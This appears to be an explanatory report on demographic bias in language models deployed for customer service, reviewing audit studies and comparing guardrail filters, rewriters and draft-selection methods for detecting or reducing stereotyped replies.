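Nyarko also raises a harder case, a chatbot that gives more cautious investment advice to users with Black-sounding names. Because these users have less money on average, the cautious advice might suit more of them than the advice other users get, but it would be wrong for every wealthy user in the group. Nyarko thinks a company may argue for using names this way, but that any such use should be deliberate.

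Recommendations also vary by group, at least when the prompt names the group. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o to list ten products for each of 15 groups, such as Asian women or Black men. They ran the prompt 15 times per group, producing 225 lists, and looked for words that set one group's lists apart. For Black people these included "hair", "oil" and "lotion", and for Asian people "facial", "tea" and "rice". Headphones and smartwatches set White people's lists apart. Latino people's lists had no distinctive words. After removing explicit references to race and gender, they could still train a classifier to tell the other groups' lists from White people's with 98% accuracy.

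This is weak evidence about how a shop's assistant would behave. The prompt named the customer's race and gender and asked why such a person would need each product, which made stereotyped answers very likely. A shopping assistant would more likely have the customer's name and purchase history. Different recommendations are not always harmful, and the lists contain no prices, so they can't show whether GPT-4o steered some groups toward worse deals. The findings on gender are unusable because the paper's text and table contradict each other. The text links women with headphones and smartwatches and reports nothing distinctive for men, but the table has no distinctive words for women and lists electric shavers and coffee makers for men.

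Advertisers may name a group on purpose, because they want a message for that audience. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write short messages for men, women and four age groups. The messages argued either for fossil fuels or for clean energy. To measure how forceful each one was, Islam added up three features of its wording:

score = (H − L)/(H + L) + (C − U)/(C + U) + 0.1 × I

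H is the number of verbs that present someone as active and in control, and L is the number that do the opposite. C counts expressions of certainty, such as "must", and U counts hedges, such as "might". I is the number of commands. For example, an invented message with six active verbs, two passive ones, three certain words, one hedge and two commands would score 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2.

Messages for men and younger people tended to be more assertive, while those for women and older people emphasized warmth, care and tradition more. Messages for men also scored higher for forcefulness, but the differences by age varied between models. The gaps grew when the prompt added a theme and a region, as a real campaign would. In the Stanford audit, adding the Blue Book price shrank the gaps because the model could base its answer on the price. A theme such as patriotism instead gives the model more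 material for a stereotype.

The score describes a message's wording and doesn't measure whether the message persuades anyone. Messages about energy policy also differ from product advertising, so the pattern may not carry over. If it did, it is unclear who would be worse off, since a pushy sales message may not benefit its reader.

### Scoring calls in contact centers

Companies also use language models to check the work of their customer-service staff. A model reads a call transcript and answers questions such as whether the employee greeted the customer or acknowledged the problem, and it may also write coaching notes. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 models on this task with 3,000 real transcripts. All three worked at Observe.AI, which sells contact-center software, one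 of them as an intern. The models judged employees, so the study is evidence about customers only by analogy. It is still useful because a model that decides whether a complaint deserves compensation also has to read a conversation and reach a verdict.

The researchers changed one thing at a time, such as the employee's name, and checked whether the model's yes-or-no answers changed. They calculated the flip rate as follows:

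flip rate = (1 / (P × N)) × Σᵢ Σ₍c,c′₎ 1[Yᵢ(c) ≠ Yᵢ(c′)]

N is the number of transcripts and P is the number of possible pairs of cues. Yᵢ(c) is the model's answer for transcript i with cue c, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. The study used six ethnic groups, which make 15 pairs, so 100 transcripts would give 1,500 comparisons. If the answers differed in 90 of them, the flip rate would be 6%.

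Averaged over all the changes, flip rates ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B. Some of these flips are random, but rerunning the same transcripts unchanged gave Claude 4 Sonnet a flip rate of only 1.3%. Larger models generally had lower flip rates. Accuracy was a poor predictor of flip rate. Claude 3.5 Haiku and one version of GPT-5 mini had similar accuracy (79% and 81%) but flip rates of 10.6% and 6.3%.

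The type of change mattered too. These are averages across the 18 models:

| What the researchers changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Employee's gender (name and pronouns) | 6.8% |
| Employee's ethnicity, name only | 6.0% |
| Employee's ethnicity, name and language cues | 9.7% |
| Employee's religion, name only | 6.3% |
| Employee's religion, name and language cues | 9.2% |
| Formality of the employee's language | 7.1% |
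| Description of the customer | 9.6% |
| Employee's past scores | 9.0% |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

The language cues included a few Spanish words for a Hispanic employee and expressions such as "Inshallah" and "God bless". Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that models handle obvious cues such as names fairly well, probably because of post-training, but retain implicit biases that language cues bring out. That would match earlier findings about dialect.

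A less troubling explanation for the results in the table is that models may simply be sensitive to small edits. Making an employee's language more or less formal flipped slightly more answers than changing the employee's gender, and adding Spanish words to a transcript is a bigger edit than replacing a name. Rerunning an unchanged transcript measures randomness, not the effect of a harmless edit. A flip rate also doesn't show which group loses, since the flips may go equally in both directions. Even if they do, individual employees would get arbitrary scores.

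Information about the customer clearly affected the employee's score. The researchers described the same caller as a VIP, a standard customer, a new subscriber or someone who had threatened to cancel, and 9.6% of the answers changed between descriptions. The description should not change an answer about, for example, whether the employee said hello. Customer records often contain such labels, so a model that handles complaints would receive them too.

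### When the right answer is unclear

The Stanford audit suggests that names matter most when a model has little other information. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea more directly in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. Police dispatch is very different from retail, but in both settings someone asks for help and a model decides how urgent the request is.

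The researchers wrote 15 pairs of emergency calls that differed only in a detail about a person's religious appearance, gender or race. The calls ranged from a woman asking shoppers for directions to a man holding coworkers hostage with a knife. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated each call on a five-point scale from no police response to the most urgent response. Each model rated every version 30 times in each of two languages, for a total of 19,800 ratings. The researchers measured bias as the average rating with the detail minus the average without it or, for gender, the woman's average minus the man's.

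Bias appeared when the seriousness of the incident was ambiguous and largely disappeared when the facts made the priority clear. Religious appearance, such as a hijab or turban, had the largest effect, followed by gender and then race. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin Chinese, and racial bias was stronger in English, so a company that serves customers in several languages can't assume that a test in one language covers the others. In several scenarios the effect was the opposite of what was expected, which Guey and colleagues take as evidence that models do more than exaggerate familiar stereotypes.

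The race comparison does not isolate the effect of race, because one version of the call described the suspect as a Black man and the other did not mention race. Any extra detail about a suspect's appearance might make a call seem more urgent, because it helps police look for a particular person. A third version with a white man would have separated the effect of race from the effect of added detail. The gender comparison avoids this problem because both versions specify a gender.

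Ambiguity may explain much of why studies of customer-facing tasks differ. Bias was hard to find when models answered factual questions for library users, and stronger when they wrote stories or guessed the price of an unspecified car. In customer service, a refund under a fixed 30-day rule resembles the factual question. A goodwill voucher is more like the unspecified car, because the model has to decide what would be fair and may have little more than a complaint and a customer record to go on. This is an inference from other tasks, but a company can easily act on it by writing down when customers get a voucher and how much it should be.

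### What stored memory adds

In the contact-center study, notes from earlier coaching changed 16.4% of answers, more than any other cue. The notes ranged from praise to criticism, such as a remark that an employee "needs more empathy". Scores for areas needing improvement differed by an average of 25.6 points out of 100 depending on which notes the model saw. The notes don't indicate which group an employee belongs to, but if an earlier judgment was biased, a system that stores it can pass the bias on to later decisions.

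Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, studied how bias might develop over time. They gave six models a long-term memory and ran each through 100 exchanges with a simulated user. The user asked ordinary exam-style questions, but another model rewrote some of them to include a prejudiced story. In one type of story, the user blamed a personal setback on the supposed faults of a social group. The rewritten messages still asked a legitimate question, and the system stored the whole exchange.

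Every 20 exchanges, the researchers tested the model on decisions about people who differed only in a group attribute. The full test has 3,776 scenarios on matters such as salary, creditworthiness and customer satisfaction, and the model scores each person from 0 to 100. Bias grew as the exchanges went on and spread to unrelated areas, so that a prejudice about one kind of group affected decisions about another.

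The researchers planted the prejudice themselves, so the result is limited evidence about bias from web text. It shows that models absorb bias from their users, but not that a model's existing bias grows by itself. The risk to customers also depends on how a company organizes memory. If each customer has a separate memory, one customer's prejudices would rarely affect anyone else. With a shared memory that collects lessons from many conversations, a few hostile remarks about a group could influence how the system treats the next customer from that group.

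### Telling the model to be fair

The simplest remedy, adding an instruction to the prompt, helps a little. In an experiment they describe as preliminary, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tried this with eight models in the contact-center task. The flip rate fell for seven of them, by up to 4.2 percentage points (Llama 4 Maverick), and rose by 0.3 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average reduction was 2.4 points. The original rates ran from about 5% to 13%, so the instruction is worth adding but leaves most of the flips in place.

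The prompt in the police-dispatch study already included a similar instruction to base ratings "exclusively on what happened", on what was still happening and on whether there was a suspect or immediate danger. This did not stop the models from giving different ratings to ambiguous calls that differed only in a person's appearance or gender. The study didn't test the models without the instruction, so it's unclear how much it helped.

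Ma and colleagues found that a standing instruction to be fair did little against biased memories, and that its effect faded as more of them accumulated. Labeling each exchange for fairness problems before the system stored it worked better, reducing the growth of bias by more than half and its spread to unrelated areas by over 40%. The label probably works better than the instruction because it stays attached to the biased exchange, so the warning comes up whenever the model retrieves that memory.

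## Filters that score an answer and block it

A post-generation filter checks a reply after the model has written it, unlike an instruction in the prompt, which is meant to influence what the model writes. The most common kind scores each draft reply for several types of harm and blocks or flags any that score too high. Companies can add such a filter to any language model without retraining it. How much the filter reduces bias depends on what the scores measure.

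### From a reply to a decision

The process has four steps:

1. The company's software passes the draft reply to the filter, sometimes along with the customer's message.
2. The filter gives the reply a score for each category of harm, such as hate or violence, usually between 0 and 1.
3. The software compares the scores, or one combined score, with a threshold.
4. If a score reaches the threshold, the software takes an action that the company chose in advance. It may block the reply and send a standard message, show a warning, log the reply for later review or hand the conversation to a person.

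The company using the filter often sets the threshold itself. In products from Automation Anywhere, which sells office automation software, the filter intervenes when the toxicity of a prompt or reply exceeds the limit the client has set.

Some filters use a classifier, a model that reads text and outputs only scores. Others use a language model trained to write a short verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The probability that this model assigns to "unsafe" can serve as the score.

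A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the reply is harmful only if the filter is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the replies it scores 0.8 are harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that two leading guardrail models, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, were among the best at telling harmful texts from harmless ones but ranked worse on calibration. A company therefore has to choose its threshold by testing the filter on replies that people have labeled.

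Filtering also takes time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a company can often check the customer's message while the main model runs, but it may have to hold back the reply until the filter has checked it.

### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold catches more biased replies, which reduces the false negative rate. It also flags more acceptable replies, which raises the false positive rate. Suppose a company tests a bias filter on 200 replies, half of them biased, and then uses it in live service, where only 1% of replies are biased. The figures in this table are invented:

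| Threshold | False negative rate | False positive rate | F1 in the test | F1 in live service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 1% | 57 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 8% | 79 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 30% | 82 | 6 |

F1 is the measure that guardrail developers report most often. It combines precision (P), the share of flagged replies that really are biased, with recall (R), the share of biased replies that the filter flags:

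F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Researchers often multiply F1 by 100, so a perfect filter scores 100. Recall is one minus the false negative rate, but precision also depends on how common bias is. Among 10,000 live replies, 100 of which are biased, a threshold of 0.2 would catch 90 biased replies and flag 2,970 acceptable ones. A threshold of 0.8 would catch only 40 but wrongly flag just 99. The 0.2 threshold has the best F1 in the test but the worst in live service, because filters that flag freely score better when many of the test texts are biased.

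Qwen3Guard, a guardrail model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a simple version of this choice built in. It labels texts as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict setting treats controversial texts as unsafe, and its loose setting lets them through. *RealGuard* (2026) gives results for both settings of the version with four billion parameters:

| | Harmful texts caught | Overall accuracy |
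|---|---|---|
| Replies, strict | 82.4% | 83.8% |
| Replies, loose | 73.9% | 83.3% |
| Prompts, strict | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| Prompts, loose | 78.3% | 91.3% |

For replies, the strict setting caught more harm and was slightly more accurate overall. For prompts, accuracy fell by more than five points because the strict setting flagged many more harmless messages. These tests cover harm in general, so the best setting for biased replies could differ.

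Artificial Analysis suggests setting the threshold according to which mistake would harm the product more. In customer service, a missed stereotype may insult someone, while a false alarm may leave a customer with a useless standard message. False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. Having a person review flagged replies makes false alarms less harmful, but in the invented example, a threshold of 0.2 would require that person to read about three in every ten replies.

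### What Salesforce's filter scores

Salesforce's Trust Layer is a set of safeguards between its customer-service software and the language model. Salesforce's training course lists five categories of toxic content, but a company blog post lists six: hate, identity attacks, violence, physical harm, sexual content and profanity. The layer's toxicity filter scores each category separately and works in six languages.

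The system combines a rule-based profanity filter with a classifier that Salesforce trained on more than 2.3 million texts. The classifier is based on DistilBERT, a small language model, and can recognize an insult that contains no swear words, provided the insult resembles something in the training data.

The software returns a yes-or-no toxicity flag along with the scores and stores both for review. Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* explains that a positive flag indicates high confidence that the text is toxic, but that text with a negative flag may still be toxic. The software has particular difficulty with region-specific language. The document leaves developers and customers to decide what to do about a flagged reply. Nebula Consulting's *Why the Einstein Trust Layer is a key part of Agentforce* says instead that Agentforce, Salesforce's software for AI agents, does not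 show flagged replies to the user. The two accounts could both be right, since an application built on the scoring service can add its own blocking rule. A company using the software should check whether its application blocks flagged replies.

Some outside writers also credit the filter with detecting bias. Team Ascend writes that the Trust Layer checks messages for "tone, safety, and bias", and Pautaran describes "toxicity checks and bias filters". They are partly right, because the hate category covers content that promotes hatred based on race, gender, religion or nationality, and the identity category covers negative or offensive content about who someone is. A reply that insulted a customer's religion should score high on at least one of them.

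The reply that told a 70-year-old customer to find a younger relative to set up the router expresses a stereotype politely. It contains no hatred, threat or swear word, so it would probably get a low score in all six categories. Salesforce's list of features in its Trust Layer includes toxicity detection but no bias detection. On the same page, Salesforce tells companies that replies can contain bias against historically marginalized groups and asks them to check for it themselves.

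Salesforce has since developed newer models. Salesforce's *SFR-Guard* describes two generations, the first built on small classifiers such as DistilBERT and the second on Phi-3-mini, a small language model from Microsoft. The first-generation models can usually read only 512 or 1,024 tokens, so the software has to split a long text and combine the scores. Phi-3-mini can read about 128,000 tokens, which lets it connect remarks that are far apart. The second-generation models can also identify the offending passage, explain the decision and rate the problem's severity.

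The severity rating comes closest to dealing with stereotypes. Salesforce gives the example of a request for a kitchen appliance advertisement aimed at women, which could unintentionally reinforce a gender stereotype. The company suggests a warning for this request, and a block for one that contains openly hateful words about a gender. But the six toxicity categories are the same as before, and products such as the Trust Layer use only some of the SFR-Guard models.

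Across a set of public safety tests, the SFR-Guard family averaged an F1 of 83.3, compared with 78.7 for GPT-4o and 71.3 for Meta's guardrail model Llama Guard 3. On Salesforce's own test of about 10,000 customer-relations texts, it scored 93, against 84.5 and 71 for the other two. Salesforce had trained its models on similar material, so the larger lead there is not surprising. The public tests cover bias but also jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) and copyright, so the average does not show how well the models detect stereotypes. Salesforce also tested for oversensitivity with harmless questions such as "How do I force kill a computer program". A keyword filter might block such questions, which would be a problem for any company that offers technical support.

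### Guardrails with a category for bias

Granite Guardian, IBM's family of guardrail models, has a separate category for social bias, defined as "prejudice based on identity or characteristics". This category could cover the reply about the router, which a filter for hate speech would probably miss. Granite Guardian answers yes or no for each category and can check the customer's message, the reply or the latest turn of a conversation.

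IBM recommends the main Granite Guardian models for uses that can tolerate moderate delay and cost, such as monitoring and spot checks. For faster checks, it offers a much smaller model that recognizes hate, abuse and profanity. A company that wants to screen every reply before sending it may therefore end up with the smaller model, which has no bias category. IBM trained and tested the main models only on English text, which also limits their use for international companies.

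Other guardrails use different categories of harm. ShieldGemma, from Google, covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, according to *AprielGuard* (2025). One of NVIDIA's guardrails has 23 categories, including identity hate, fraud and unauthorized advice, but none specifically for stereotypes. AprielGuard itself, from the business software company ServiceNow, covers bias.

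These differences affect what the models flag. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured agreement among three guardrails using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge had a kappa of 0.60, but Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard had a kappa of only 0.30. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy and give more weight to privacy and intellectual property.

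A company can also write its own rule for the filter. Granite Guardian accepts custom criteria, and gpt-oss-safeguard, a guardrail from OpenAI, classifies text according to a written policy that the user supplies. The rule might be to flag any reply that assumes a customer lacks a skill because of age. This option is promising because the company can describe the stereotypes most likely to come up in its business. IBM warns that custom definitions need testing, and for that the company would need its own examples of biased and acceptable replies.

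### Hate speech, stereotypes and occupations

*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on 46,781 English texts from 12 datasets. The texts included hate speech, stereotypes and sentences that link a gender with an occupation. The task was to identify whether a text was biased and which of nine characteristics, such as race, disability or age, it targeted.

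The researchers gave Llama Guard 3 and several general-purpose models a written policy that defined the task, with or without worked examples. They also fine-tuned smaller models, meaning that they trained them further on labeled texts from the same datasets. These are F1 scores for the simpler question of whether a text is biased:

| Dataset | Content | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 70B | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
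|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hate speech | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic text written by AI | 84 | 82 | 83 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 50 | 95 | 97 |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 36 | 76 | 77 |
| BBQ | Stereotypes | 17 | 74 | 95 |
| BEC-Pro | Gender and occupation | 0 | 92 | 100 |

Llama Guard 3 did as well as the others on hate speech and had the highest score on ToxiGen. It did far worse on stereotypes, even though its prompt contained the policy on bias and ten examples. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that guardrails are not enough to detect social bias.

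The score of 0 for occupations is the least worrying. A sentence such as "The mechanic said he would call back" (an invented example) is harmless in most replies, and a filter that blocked it would be a nuisance. If a model always calls mechanics "he", the bias is in the pattern across many replies.

The low scores on CrowS-Pairs, whose sentences state stereotypes openly, are harder to excuse. The researchers used only the more biased sentence in each pair, so every text counts as biased and no false positives are possible. An F1 of 50 therefore means that Llama Guard 3 caught about a third of the sentences.

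Overall F1 scores from this test can mislead because around 70% of the texts are biased, so a detector that flagged every text would score about 82. Without worked examples, the general-purpose models scored only 82 to 84, and they wrongly flagged between 53% and 77% of the unbiased texts. Llama Guard 3 scored 68.9 but wrongly flagged only 18.4% of the unbiased texts. Its errors may be less damaging in a filter that has to let ordinary replies through.

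The fine-tuned detectors missed far fewer biased texts than Llama Guard 3, but they all wrongly flagged more of the unbiased ones. The increase was small for one version of DeBERTa, a small model that classifies text, which had a false positive rate of 20.3%. It missed 7.5% of the biased texts, while Llama Guard 3 missed 44.0%. It took about 0.1 seconds per text, compared with 0.3 for Llama Guard 3. The smallest detector took 0.013 seconds and still had an F1 above 90, so cost and speed are no obstacle to checking every reply for stereotypes.

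Part of this advantage comes from the test itself. The detectors learned from the same 12 datasets they were tested on. The researchers removed test texts that closely resembled the training texts, but each dataset still has its own style and labeling rules. DeBERTa's perfect score on BEC-Pro suggests that it learned to recognize how that dataset's sentences are built. The three datasets without any unbiased texts, including CrowS-Pairs, are even easier, because a detector can learn to label anything in that style as biased. Training on 11 datasets and testing on the twelfth would better indicate how the detectors would handle a company's replies.

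Chatbot replies also differ from the texts in the test, many of which are social media posts or single sentences written to study bias. Llama Guard is designed to check conversations, so it might score better on real replies. False positives may also be less common on real replies, because most replies about a bill or a delivery don't mention a group. Many of the unbiased texts in the test do, and some describe prejudice in order to criticize it, which makes them easy to mistake for biased ones.

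### Newer guardrails and real replies

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 on longer model-written answers to test whether compressing a model made them more or less biased. To check the results, a graduate student labeled 400 of the answers without seeing Llama Guard's verdicts. Llama Guard was right 88% of the time when it found no change in bias, but on two of the sets of answers it was wrong fairly often when it reported a change. This is better than the results on stereotypes would suggest, but it depends on one person's labels and concerns changes between pairs of answers.

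Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024, but the newer Llama Guard 4 does not appear to solve the problem. In *RealGuard*, Llama Guard 4 caught 52.5% of harmful replies and Llama Guard 3 caught 53.6%. Choosing a different guardrail made more difference, since Qwen3Guard caught over 80% in its strict setting. The gap was even wider in *SalamahBench* (2026), which compared guardrails with human labels on Arabic replies. Qwen3Guard caught 89.0% of unsafe replies, Llama Guard 4 caught 23.4%, and a third guardrail, PolyGuard, caught 6.7%. Accuracy alone can hide such a low catch rate. PolyGuard's overall accuracy was 59.0%, but a filter that called every reply safe would have scored 57.6%.

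These figures concern harm in general. Artificial Analysis, in partnership with NVIDIA, tested some of the newest guardrails, including Granite Guardian 4.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5. The test used 7,232 prompts, many of them real messages to a chatbot, but no chatbot replies and no dataset about bias. A company can use the results to judge how a guardrail handles abusive customers, but not whether it would detect a stereotype in an answer from the company's own model.

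Researchers have also built detectors for social bias. *LLM BiasScope* (2026), a system for comparing the bias in different models' answers, uses a small classifier trained to find generalizations about groups, unfair claims and stereotypes. The classifier reached an F1 of 80 on the dataset its developers made for it. Like the fine-tuned detectors, it may score lower on text from elsewhere. Still, its categories are much closer than the six that Salesforce scores to the bias a polite reply might contain.

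### Bias that appears later in a conversation

Most of these tests judge single texts, but a complaint can take many messages to resolve. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) studied how bias appears over a whole conversation, starting from 240 stereotypes about age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. GPT-4o mini played the user. It wrote each new message in response to the tested model's last answer, and steered the conversation toward one of the stereotypes without stating it openly. The six tested models, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did not receive the original stereotype.

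GPT-4o mini also acted as the judge model, counting an answer as biased if the answer expressed the stereotype or made it seem reasonable. When the user asked directly about a stereotype in a single message, 2% to 13% of answers were biased, depending on the model. In five-turn conversations, GPT-4o mini was told either to ask neutral questions or to draw out bias indirectly. At least one answer was biased in 9% to 16% of the neutral conversations and in 15% to 26% of those meant to draw out bias.

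When the conversations ran to ten turns, bias first appeared between turns 6 and 10 in a further 8% to 11% of them. Longer conversations give a model more chances to write something biased, but the share of biased answers at each turn rose and fell without a clear trend. For every model, more conversations first showed bias in the first five turns than in the next five. A company that tests only opening replies will still miss some of the bias.

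Hida and colleagues then applied ShieldGemma to the finished conversations. It scored every user message and every answer from 0 to 1, and any score of 0.5 or more blocked that turn and everything after it. For comparison, they used an older test with scripted user messages, some openly prejudiced or pushy. ShieldGemma blocked most of the conversations in that test by the fifth turn. It blocked fewer of the conversations in which GPT-4o mini adapted its questions, and some of the answers it let through were biased.

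Lowering the threshold might not help much. ShieldGemma's average score for answers in the adaptive conversations was between 0.05 and 0.10, below the threshold of 0.5. These averages include unbiased answers, so the biased ones may have scored higher. If they scored only slightly higher, a threshold low enough to catch them would also block many harmless answers. Qwen3Guard labeled 5% to 20% of the material unsafe or controversial, depending on the model and the type of question. That rate is similar to the judge's, but the two may not have flagged the same answers.

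Some of the answers that got through were borderline. Three of the researchers labeled 125 answers themselves, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict 79% of the time. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.70 on a measure suited to cases where one label is much more common, but only 0.31 on the more familiar Cohen's kappa. In one conversation, the user asked whether it was a valid concern that children are more trouble than they are worth. The model said yes and listed financial strain and stress among the reasons, but added that many people find parenthood rewarding. Both the judge and the human majority called this biased, but many readers would disagree, and letting it through would not be a serious failure for a filter.

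The conversations were also about stereotypes from the start, which is unusual in customer service, so the percentages don't apply there. A similar problem could still come up in a complaint. Suppose a customer blames a late parcel on the nationality of the drivers, and the model replies sympathetically that the frustration is completely understandable. That reply isn't offensive by itself. A filter can recognize the problem only if it also reads the customer's message, so a company should give it the conversation as well as the draft reply.

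## Filters that rewrite an answer or choose among several

A filter that blocks a biased reply leaves the customer with a standard message. Other filters are meant to provide a usable answer instead. They may prompt the model to correct its own draft, pass the draft to a second model for rewriting, or generate several drafts and keep the one with the best fairness score. These methods take longer than running a small classifier because a model has to write more text before the company can send a reply.

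### Asking the model to correct its draft

In self-debiasing, the model first answers as usual. The company's software then sends the whole conversation, including this draft, back to the same model with an instruction to remove any bias. The customer receives only the second answer, and the extra wait is about the time the model takes to write one more reply.

Gallegos, Aponte and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 15,556 questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. Each question describes people from two social groups but doesn't give enough information to answer. One mentions a grandfather and a daughter and asks who forgets things. The right answer is always that it is impossible to tell. The researchers measured bias as follows:

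bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / definite answers − 1)

A definite answer picks one of the two groups. The score is 0 if the model never guesses or if it guesses for and against the stereotype equally often, and 1 if it always picks the stereotyped answer. Self-debiasing lowered the score from 0.136 to 0.023 and raised accuracy from 70% to 82%. These figures imply that the model guessed less often and that stereotyped answers fell from about 73% of its definite answers to about 56%.

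In another version, the model explained which answer options relied on invalid assumptions before it chose one. This lowered the score to 0.045 and used about 4.0 million tokens, compared with 3.4 million for correcting a draft and 1.5 million for answering once.

Correcting drafts made GPT-4o mini much less accurate on a different set of BBQ questions, in which the text does contain the answer. It got 94% of these right at first but only 61% after it was told to remove bias. Nearly all the lost answers became "unknown", which rose from 5% of answers to 38%. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a cautious answer may be preferable when a model is uncertain, but a customer whose record contains the answer would get worse help. Every BBQ question involves social groups, so the effect may be smaller on ordinary questions about bills.

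Self-correction also depends on the model detecting the problem and acting on it. In *Self-Debias* (2026), researchers forced models to start their reasoning with a biased statement. The models detected the stereotype in 12% to 33% of cases, but typically reached a biased conclusion anyway. This is a harsh test because the researchers planted the statement, but it is still a reason to request a correction in a separate step, as self-debiasing does, rather than rely on the model to correct itself while reasoning.

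### Passing the draft to a second model

A rewriter is a separate model that receives the draft, sometimes with the customer's message, and returns an edited version. The customer has to wait for the new text, but using a small rewriter and sending it only the drafts that a classifier has flagged can reduce the delay. *UnBias-Plus* (2026) presents a rewriter built on a model with four billion parameters. It lists each biased phrase with the type of bias, its severity, an explanation and a suggested replacement, and also writes a neutral version of the whole text. An employee could use the list to review a reply, or the software could send the neutral version automatically.

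Suppose a customer of 70 asks a broadband company for a plan that can handle video calls and films. The model drafts this reply:

> People your age often find technology confusing, so I'd recommend our Assisted plan at $55 a month.

The rewriter changes it to:

> I'd recommend our Assisted plan at $55 a month. It includes extra phone support.

The new reply no longer contains a stereotype. But suppose a 30-year-old customer makes the same request and the model recommends the Standard plan, which has the same speed and costs $40. If both customers follow the advice, the older one pays $180 more a year for support that customer did not request. The rewriter has removed the representational harm but not the allocational harm. It has also deleted the only sentence that revealed why the model chose the more expensive plan.

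Developers have good reason to make the rewriter preserve an answer's content, since it may not have the price list or the customer's record and letting it change the recommendation would be risky. But preservation is hard to guarantee. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026) reused the climate messages from the earlier study of forceful wording. A small model edited pairs of messages written for different genders or age groups to make them more alike. The software accepted an edit only if a judge model rated the pair as more alike and the new text stayed close to the original in wording and length. Even so, one accepted edit changed the age group addressed and a substantive recommendation. Under the method that edited the most pairs, automated checks flagged a possible change of meaning in about 24% of all pairs, though some of these flags may be false alarms.

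The best methods reduced the overall difference between messages for men and women by only about 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 3, as scored by a separate judge model. Simple word edits did worse. Rules that changed features such as hedges and commands cut the average gap in forcefulness from 0.73 to 0.31, but the messages moved slightly further apart in tone, as scored by two independent judge models. Islam's rewriter also had the advantage of comparing each message with the one for the other group, which a company's filter normally couldn't do.

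### Choosing among several drafts

Some filters choose among several drafts. The main model writes several replies to the same message, with enough randomness to make them differ. A scoring model rates each one, and the software sends the reply with the highest score. If the main model writes the drafts at the same time, the customer may not wait much longer, but four drafts take roughly four times as much computing as one.

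Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, combines fairness and fluency in one score:

score = α × fairness + (1 − α) × fluency

The fairness weight α is between 0 and 1, and fluency gets the weight 1 − α. Suppose one draft scores 0.9 for fairness and 0.5 for fluency, while another scores 0.4 and 0.9. The fairer draft wins by 0.70 to 0.65 when α is 0.5, but loses by 0.62 to 0.75 when α is 0.3.

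Raheem compared this kind of selection with a method in which a judge model explains what is wrong and the main model tries again. On 200 English and Urdu prompts, criticism reduced bias more than selection did. Each round of criticism took one extra run of the main model and two of the judge. Selection needed no extra runs of the main model, but only because Raheem applied it to single words, for which the model already calculates many alternatives. To select among whole replies, the model has to write every draft.

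Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, warn that ordinary selection among drafts can pick the least bad of several unacceptable answers, and that on hard prompts this risk grows with the number of drafts. They trained a scoring model to judge whether an answer was good enough as well as whether it was better than the others, which reduced such failures by 70% in their tests. A company could similarly set a minimum score and hand the conversation to a person if no draft reached it.

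BiasFilter starts choosing before the replies are finished. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFilter*, first collected 30,000 answers from five models to prompts about age, gender, race and religion. GPT-4 rated each answer for bias from 0 to 99. For each prompt, the researchers paired the least biased answer with the most biased one. They kept pairs that were at least 15 points apart on a second rating, and human annotators checked those. This left 4,195 pairs, which they used to train a copy of Llama 3 to make the less biased answer more probable. The fairness score, or reward, compares this copy with the original model at every token:

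reward for a token = w × log(p₁ / p₀)

Here p₁ is the probability the trained copy gives to the token, p₀ is the original model's probability, and w is a weight that shrinks as the answer gets longer. A token that is twice as probable under the trained copy as under the original raises the answer's score, and one that is half as probable lowers it by the same amount.

In the main tests, the process worked like this:

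1. The main model begins several versions of a reply.
2. After 128 tokens, the software adds up the rewards for each version.
3. It keeps the best four and drops the rest.
4. The main model continues the remaining versions in different ways, producing up to eight candidates.
5. The software repeats the scoring every 128 tokens, up to a limit of 512, and then sends the version with the highest reward.

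The last step is ordinary selection after generation. The earlier steps act during generation, so the main model doesn't finish poor drafts or continue from a biased opening. With eight candidates, the model still writes up to eight times as much text as for one reply. Many customer-service replies are shorter than 128 tokens, so only the final selection would affect them.

Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate the results for bias. These are average scores across age, gender, race and religion, where lower is better:

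| Model | Continuing a text, before | After | Conversation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16.5 | 10.5 | 17.1 | 14.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.3 | 16.8 | 16.0 | 11.0 |
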